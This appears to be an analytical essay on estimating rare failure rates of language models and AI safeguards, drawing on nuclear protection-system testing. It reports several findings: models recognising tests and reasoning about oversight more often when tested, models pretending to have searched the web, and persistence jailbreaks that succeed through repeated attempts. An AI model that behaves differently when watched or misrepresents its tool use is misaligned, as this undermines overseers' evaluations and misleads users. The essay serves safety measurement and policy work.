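An AI developer has records of what its users ask, while nuclear engineers have to calculate how often serious faults occur. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT users' conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next answer. An AI grader checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, they ran the same grader on the new model's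 real conversations.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When a misbehaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts on the same categories. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall, because that model misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as now part of the company's safety review.

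The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With an error of that size, a system predicted to give 1,200 harmful answers a week would actually give about 25,000. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the live service. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

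So the developer can approximately meet the profile condition for ordinary chat. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attachments and OpenAI's coding agent. Outsiders have to use public records. Estimates from the 2023 and 2024 records were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. People can also use a model's new abilities in ways that don't appear in any old conversation.

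A single failure rate for a model can also mislead. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Users whose questions resemble the second test would see about five times as many errors as those whose questions resemble the first.

A language model may also answer one wording of a question well and another badly, whereas a calculator treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test with one prompt for each task would miss this, but real messages already vary in wording.

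### Users who look for failures

Some users search for requests that make an AI system give harmful answers, whereas pumps do not stop in ways chosen to defeat the protection software. Angell and colleagues show that persistence alone can produce such answers. Their 313 requests, such as one for an email that deceives people into revealing their bank details, used no special tricks.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 attempts |
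|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models that anyone can download, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial ones. But for any model, if a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, someone who repeats it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

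Attackers also change their requests when a defence stops them, so the mix of demands depends on the system under test. A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic puts no limit on what a determined attacker can get. Zhao therefore confines reliability claims to a stated population of users and leaves attackers to a separate security argument based on worst cases.

### Repeated requests and long conversations

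Replaying the same demand on protection software adds no evidence. A language model usually picks its words at random, so repeating a request does provide evidence, but only about that request. Suppose a model had answered all 313 requests 10,000 times each without harm. For new requests, this would support only a failure rate below about 1 in 105 at 95% confidence, because if 1 request in 105 always produced a harmful answer, a random sample of 313 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. Counting the 3.13 million answers as separate requests would wrongly suggest a rate below 1 in a million.

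Answers within a conversation also depend on each other. If 2,000 failure-free answers come from 100 conversations, and a conversation that goes wrong stays wrong, the tester has only 100 independent trials. The supported failure rate is then 1 in 34 instead of 1 in 668. Different conversations can also share a cause of failure, such as an outdated document that the service retrieves for many users.

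Testers can largely restore independence by treating a whole conversation as one trial and sampling conversations separately. They then need 3 million conversations, which is expensive but possible.

### Frequent updates

The statistics require the software to stay the same, but an AI system does so only briefly. The four releases that Williams and colleagues studied came out within about eight months. Zhao also counts the developer's standing instructions to the model, the filters, the retrieved documents and the routing between models as part of the service, and any of these can change without a new release. In OpenAI's data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in service than between successive models, partly because of such changes.

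After a change to a reactor's protection program, statistical testing must start again. The same rule would be much less of a burden for an AI developer, because trials are easy to run. The harder problem is the operating record, which restarts with every version just as it becomes large enough to be useful. Repairs to an AI system can also affect more of its behavior. A programmer who corrects a temperature limit can show which lines changed, but further training to remove one kind of harmful answer can alter the responses to any request.

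### AI graders as the oracle

Nobody can read 3 million answers, so developers use other AI models to grade them. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it raises about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million trials. If the true failure rate is 1 in a million, those trials also contain about three real failures. People can check 3,000 answers, so the false alarms are manageable.

Missed failures are more serious, especially if the grader always misses the same type. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after each release. A grader that overlooks one kind of deception would overlook it both times, so the forecast would match the outcome even though both were wrong. Their comparison therefore tests the sample and the environment but not the grader. Zhao adds that agreement between several AI judges cannot reveal a bias they share, and recommends that experts audit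 a sample of cases.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. A simulated reactor fault should end in a shutdown, but reasonable people disagree about whether an answer is harmful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any failure to refuse, and both plus gibberish. The ratio between two models' failure rates depends on the definition. A claimed failure rate of 1 in a million therefore needs a written definition of failure and a measured rate of missed failures. The claim is weakest for failures that graders find hard to recognise.

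### When the model can recognise a test

Protection software can respond differently to a test only if the test harness changes its inputs. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

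If a model behaves differently when a request looks like a test, then requests that look like tests and requests that look real are two kinds of demand. Bishop and Povyakalo's method for a changed mix of demands then gives a worst-case bound on the failure rate. Suppose 1.1% of 3 million failure-free tests look real, compared with 94.6% of actual conversations. The bound rises 86-fold, from 1 in a million to about 1 in 12,000. If every test is recognisable as a test, the tests give no useful bound.

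A model that can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked may not behave differently in tests, but there is some evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on the difference. In tests of misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed the oversight process in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. A monitor also judged more often in the tests that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions.

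Tests built from real conversations largely avoid the problem. On all three measures, the rates in these tests were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. Two of the measures depend on the model writing down its reasoning, so they could miss a model that reacts to tests without mentioning them.

### Long agent tasks

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The whole task is the natural unit of testing, since an early step can change all the later ones. If each of 200 steps had an independent 1 in a million chance of a harmful action, the chance per task would be about 1 in 5,000. Trials also take much longer. If a task takes an hour, running 3 million tasks on 1,000 copies of the agent takes 125 days, and the next version may be out by then.

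The test environment is harder to copy too. An agent may read files, run programs and send messages, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to the network.

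They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees. A judge model compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra information and 49.5% when the imitator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have missed the same differences. Even if the simulation were perfect, 120,000 tasks without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 40,000, at 95% confidence.

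### Forecasting from the worst few requests

With plain sampling, a trial that does not fail provides little information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from each trial by measuring how likely the request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

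The highest elicitation probability in a sample rises as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest probability among n requests, −log p falls by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In the example below, it falls by a third.

| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
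| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The researchers tested the method by generating 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, making a forecast from a small part of each set, and comparing the forecast with the rest. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their forecasts of the worst request, 72% were this close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

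The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the data. The method uses only the ten highest values, so a few unusual requests can change the forecast. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones means extrapolating by six. They also assumed that test and real requests come from the same mix and that users do not adapt.

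*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that such a forecast can be wrong if real use includes a rare kind of request missing from the test set. No statistical method can solve this problem, for reactors or for AI. As a remedy, the paper proposes training the model so that its highest risk scores in a small sample predict those in a large one. Designers of protection software do something similar when they limit stored data to make statistical testing easier.

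### Making rare answers common

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to test a version of the system that fails more often and correct for the difference. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probabilities of outputs from small models that were too rare to measure by random sampling. They found that searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but the rare event is still a single output word.

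Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They shift a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from this altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose a harmful answer has a 1 in 10 chance under the altered model and 1 in 10,000 under the original. In 500 samples, about 50 answers are harmful, and each counts as one-thousandth of a failure:

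50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500 = 1 in 10,000

Drawing 500 plain samples would give only a 5% chance of finding a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The estimate is reliable only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. A reader of *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method for a small model, gives an example involving insults. If the altered model has learned to say "numbskull" while the original would say "buffoon", the method measures the wrong word and underestimates how often the original insults people.

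*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model behaves severely badly without access to its internals. The researchers start with random prompts, keep the fraction that produce the worst behaviour, generate variations of those prompts and repeat. If they keep one-tenth each round and half of the sample is severe after three rounds, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. With as few as 200 trials, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. But they build the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results are reference measures, not rates in real use.

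These methods greatly reduce the number of trials needed. So far they have mostly measured failure rates that plain sampling could also measure, and researchers check them by comparing the two results. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) is named for 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000, but its precise estimates, with standard errors of about 1%, are for models that fail 10 to 100 times more often.

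### What prior confidence is worth for a self-driving car

Researchers on autonomous vehicles faced the same shortage of evidence earlier. To show with 95% confidence that cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they must drive 300 million miles without one. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need 30 years to do this. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) proposed using conservative Bayesian inference to account for what an assessor already believes about the car.

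In a simple version, the assessor has a confidence θ that the car is ten times better than the target. The worst case consistent with this puts the remaining doubt on a car just worse than the target. With p for the target rate per mile and n for the number of failure-free miles:

odds that the car meets the target = θ/(1 − θ) × e^(0.9 × n × p)

| Confidence before the road tests | Failure-free miles for 95% confidence |
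|---|---|
| 10% | 571 million |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |

Strong confidence beforehand cuts the miles needed by almost three-quarters, while 50% confidence saves nothing compared with the standard formula. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore finds the method useful when a car's design justifies high expectations, and warns that naive attempts to be conservative can produce optimistic results. It also rejects safety claims based on how quickly human drivers' takeovers become rarer. Zhao and colleagues had fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data, and regarded the models as an aid to planning tests. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the miles must also be driven with the software version that the claim covers.

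A language model's developer would find it harder to justify the prior. Nobody writes a specification for what each part of the model does, so there is no code review or proof to support a 90% belief before testing. Good results from earlier models are some evidence, but only if the new model resembles them.

Modest claims need no such prior. Zhao, who also led the work on vehicles, gives an illustrative claim that a customer support service fails seriously in at most 2.5% of billing conversations. Only 119 conversations without a serious failure would support that claim at 95% confidence. In his example, the estimated rate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the service does not pass. Nobody has yet tested his full method on a real service.

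### What nuclear regulators say about AI

In September 2024 ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper classifies uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without people. The most demanding group contains systems whose failure could significantly affect safety and whose output nobody can check in time, such as AI-optimised control and protection algorithms.

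The regulators write that the consequences of failure may be so high in some applications that using AI would be "very challenging to justify". They expect designers to use the simplest suitable technology, to combine AI with conventional systems that can stop its failures from causing harm, and never to rely on a single layer of defence. They accept that new techniques may eventually verify AI for such roles. The document is not formal guidance and does not cover how to quantify the risk.

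Statistical testing could work better for a neural network with fixed weights in a protection system than for a language model in a chat service. The network could read temperatures and pressures, start every demand from the same state, and be tested with the same simulated faults and oracle as ordinary code. A run of failure-free tests would then support the same pfd as it would for a conventional program. However, the network would lack the evidence for production excellence, because it has no line-by-line logic that static analysis could compare with a specification. If the network kept learning in service, the statistical evidence would no longer apply either.

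AI can also affect a protection system from outside. The regulators describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine, so the turbine trips more often and shuts the reactor down each time. The protection system would then fail more often each year, even though its pfd had not changed. A safety case covering only the AI system's own failures would leave out this effect.

Later work has concentrated on less demanding roles. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, April 2026) describes the first cycle of an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project, in which experts from across the nuclear field worked through an example of AI that monitors a power station in real time.

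## Should credit for AI safeguards be capped in the same way?

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour of an AI system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set for a chat assistant. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. One filter checks each request before the model answers, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. The developer also verifies users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays people who report weaknesses.

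Like a protection system, an AI safeguard matters only at certain times, when someone attempts a harmful use or the model starts to do something harmful. The equivalent of a pfd is the miss rate, the proportion of these cases that the safeguard fails to stop. A developer with several safeguards may want to multiply their miss rates, as the designers of Sizewell B multiplied the pfds of two protection systems.

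### What each nuclear rule would become

ONR chose its figures for reactors, so an AI regulator would need its own, but each rule has a plausible counterpart.

| ONR's rule for computer-based systems | Counterpart for AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| Credit of about 3 in 10 without a robust justification | A filter with no published evidence counts as missing at least 3 attempts in 10 |
| More credit for stronger evidence | A lower miss rate if outsiders have tested the safeguard against fresh attempts |
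| At best 1 in 10,000 for one system | A lowest miss rate for any one safeguard, whatever the test results |
| A factor of ten for several low-grade systems together | One joint limit for all the filters and monitors that rely on similar models |
| Independent checks of the final version | Outside tests of the released model together with its filters |
| A simple second system that is not computer-based | A barrier that works without a trained model |

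The second rule would sharply limit credit for filters that are themselves AI models. Such filters lack most of the evidence for production excellence, so the case for them rests almost entirely on tests. If a regulator applied ONR's approach strictly, most AI safeguards would probably stay near the default credit.

The rule about the final version is also hard to apply to AI safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours to close newly reported weaknesses, so no version is final for more than a day. Rerunning the same tests after each update would show little, because the developer adds known attempts to the training data. The testers would need new attempts each time.

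### Three layers that each miss 1%

Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each misses 1% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this product as the arithmetic behind layered defences, and notes that it needs correcting where the layers don't fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) does the same calculation for techniques that each fail once in 100 times and gets a combined failure rate of 1 in 10 billion, which requires five techniques. The paper then considers whether such techniques share ways of failing.

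If 0.5% of attempts are of a kind that defeats all three layers, each layer could still miss 1% in its own tests, but the three together would miss at least 0.5%. That is at least 5,000 times the one-in-a-million rate found by multiplying the three miss rates. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 50 would succeed, while the multiplied rate implies one success in every hundred such batches. A single layer would let through about 100, so adding the other two would only halve the number of successes.

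For the product to be right to within a factor of two, the layers could share no more than about one in 10,000 of their misses. That would be hard to achieve with safeguards that may have learned from similar data. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of checks on the actions of AI agents, cites research in which models from different companies agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong, and a finding that models with more errors in common are worse at overseeing each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If these findings hold for safeguards, buying a filter from another company would help less than it seems, and the problem could grow with each generation of models.

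In this example, a joint limit would keep the developer's estimate much closer to the truth. If a regulator credited the three layers together with no more than the best of them, the estimate would be 1 in 100, twice the real figure of 1 in 200. If it allowed a combined factor of ten for all three, as ONR does for control systems, the estimate would be 20 times too pessimistic. Without a limit, the estimate is too optimistic by a factor of 5,000.

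However, the example shows that testers could measure the overlap. If they sent the same 1,000 attempts through all three layers, each layer would miss about ten, and all three would miss the same five or so. Independent layers would almost never share even one miss. Joint failures of two protection systems are too rare to observe this way, but AI safeguards with a 1% miss rate fail often enough. The closest earlier measurement that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* found covered seven defences on a single model. It used only single messages to a chatbot and did not measure correlation in the longer tasks of AI agents.

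### A safety case measured in hours

Safety cases for AI are recent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides them into four parts: the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases, which they compare with established practice in safety-critical industries.

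Clymer and colleagues give the most detailed published example for safeguards. The main claim is that the assistant adds no more than some amount of expected harm, T, which might be a number of deaths a year. Instead of a miss rate, they measure how long it takes people to get past the safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm.
2. A red team, whose members are paid to try to evade the safeguards, works through the set, and the developer records how many requests each member has fulfilled after a given time.
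3. The developer estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given number of hours, and how many hours novices would be willing to spend.
4. The developer combines these figures and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

For example, if evading the safeguards takes 100 hours, a novice prepared to spend 300 hours has 200 left for everything else. The model then uses the lower chance of success that goes with 200 hours.

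This method adds together the time that each safeguard contributes. During the main test, the developer doesn't ban red-team accounts, but adds time to a member's score whenever a ban would have occurred. A second red team estimates how much time a ban adds. Suppose bans add 20 hours to the 100. If they actually add nothing, the developer loses 20 hours of credit. When miss rates are multiplied, a single useless layer with a claimed miss rate of 1% makes the combined rate appear a hundred times lower than it is. Adding hours is therefore safer, although an error of 20 hours could still matter a lot if the chance of success rises steeply with time.

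The safety case also allows for safeguards that stop working. The developer keeps testing after release and must bring the risk back down within a set period, for which Clymer and colleagues use one month as a placeholder. They also require an upper bound on the risk that would emerge in that period if the safeguards suddenly became ineffective. Response time alone can limit the credit safeguards receive. If harm would accrue evenly over a year without safeguards, and the safeguards fail completely for one month, they reduce the year's risk by at most a factor of twelve, however well they work in the other eleven months.

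T limits the risk that the developer will accept, but the method does not limit how much risk reduction the developer may credit to the safeguards. A long red-team campaign with few successes could therefore support a claim that they reduce risk by a very large amount.

### What developers have committed to

Most leading AI developers have a frontier safety policy, which describes how they will keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies. In the policies it compares, developers say they intend to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

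OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, which said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

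卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, gives some of the procedures:

- someone on another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond;
- the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run;
- auditors get enough access to check the case;
- training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

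The dissenting report is the closest of these to ONR's independent confidence building, but its author works for the same company. The automatic pause is a more promising counterpart to a simple backup, since a timer doesn't have to understand what the model is doing. But the pause acts only if the monitoring system raises an alert, so it cannot help with anything the monitors miss.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi called the guidelines a good list and thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them all out. But he doubted they would together make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

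According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and organised its protections in four layers so that it would depend less on any single one. At each stage, reviewers decide whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. They are right to judge the protections together, but OpenAI does not give a miss rate for the whole set or a limit on the credit for it. The company also has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its own containment systems. If similar models share blind spots, a test in which these teams find no weaknesses deserves less credit than one in which people or unrelated tools find none.

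Outside checks have already been useful. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. ONR would require a British nuclear operator in the same position to repair the faults and look for similar ones.

OpenAI has since suggested industry-wide thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, but the proposal leaves open what the first threshold would be and how to meet it.

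### Auditors without a number to check

Illinois has the first American state law that requires outside audits of large AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits start in January 2028, and a developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

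*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published framework for catastrophic risks. If the framework multiplied three miss rates of 1% to claim 1 in a million, an auditor who found that the company had done the calculation as described might have no grounds to object. A claim limit would give the auditor a reason to reject the figure, but unless the law set one, companies would have to set it themselves.

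Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four "layers" of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Only the controls act directly on a harmful attempt. The other three layers check the controls, so multiplying the four failure rates would not make sense. The accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

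Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires. Two companies could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The objection is sound, although her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements. ONR's rules for independent checks would achieve little if a supplier could choose a checker who had helped design the system.

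Some of these gaps may close. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. It also supported two California bills, one to set up a process for designating qualified assessors and the other to set independence requirements for AI auditors (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body by early 2027, which could set a limit on credit if its members wanted one.

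None of these safety cases, policies, laws and agreements appears to set a numerical limit on the credit for a safeguard or a group of safeguards.

### What a cap would prevent

The strongest reason for a cap is the gap between 1 in a million and 5 in 1,000. Developers already describe their protections as layers, and the obvious way to estimate their combined reliability is to multiply the layers' failure probabilities.

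A cap would also change what developers do once they have claimed all the credit it allows. Suppose people make 10,000 harmful attempts a year and the developer can tolerate one success. With a joint limit of 1 in 100, the estimate would stay at 100 successes even if the developer added more filters of the same kind. The developer would have to withhold the dangerous ability from most users or find a different kind of barrier. ONR's limit has a similar effect on reactor designers.

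A cap on credit could work even if nobody knew exactly how much the layers of safeguards overlap. Tests can measure the overlap only for the kinds of bypass attempt that testers have thought of.

### Adaptive attackers and missing backups

The main objection to a fixed cap is that attackers adapt, so a kind of attempt that succeeds will spread. If the kind that defeats all three layers grows from 0.5% of attempts to 20%, the miss rate rises to at least 1 in 5, even though the safeguards haven't changed. A cap that credits the safeguards with a miss rate of 1 in 100 would then be at least 20 times too generous. Because a fixed cap can look cautious when it isn't, an AI regulator would need credit to expire unless recent tests renew it. Clymer and colleagues' continuous testing does something like this.

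Nobody knows the demand rate either, because a developer sees only the attempts that its safeguards catch. Suppose they block 9,900 in a year. Another 100 succeeded if the miss rate is 1%, and another 1,100 if it is 10%, but the developer sees the same 9,900 in both cases. Capping the credit doesn't supply the demand rate, so calculating an accident rate would still require guesswork.

AI safeguards may have no simple backup. A hard-wired circuit can compare a pressure with a limit, but no simple device can recognise dangerous advice in a written answer. Containment during training is easier, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. For misuse, the best candidates for a backup are outside the AI system. OpenAI supports a third California bill that would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. This screening checks the order rather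 than the conversation, but it covers only one route to one kind of harm, and the AI developer cannot control how well it works.

Finally, a numerical limit can lead people to think more is known than actually is. ONR's figure at least rests on decades of licensing experience and a framework of reliability bands. A limit of 1 in 100 for AI filters would have neither, and developers with poor evidence might assume they were entitled to claim it. It would also count every missed attempt equally, whether the result was a misleading email or help with a weapon, unless the regulator set separate limits for each.

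A regulator could get most of the benefit of a joint limit without choosing a number, by letting a developer claim for a set of safeguards only what recent tests of the whole set support. In the three-layer example, 299 representative attempts without a success would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that no more than 1 in 100 attempts succeeds. A set that lets through 1 in 200 would pass that test about 22% of the time, but it would almost never pass the 2,995 attempts needed to claim 1 in 1,000. A numerical cap would still be useful against kinds of attempt that no tester has tried, though the number would be hardest to justify there.
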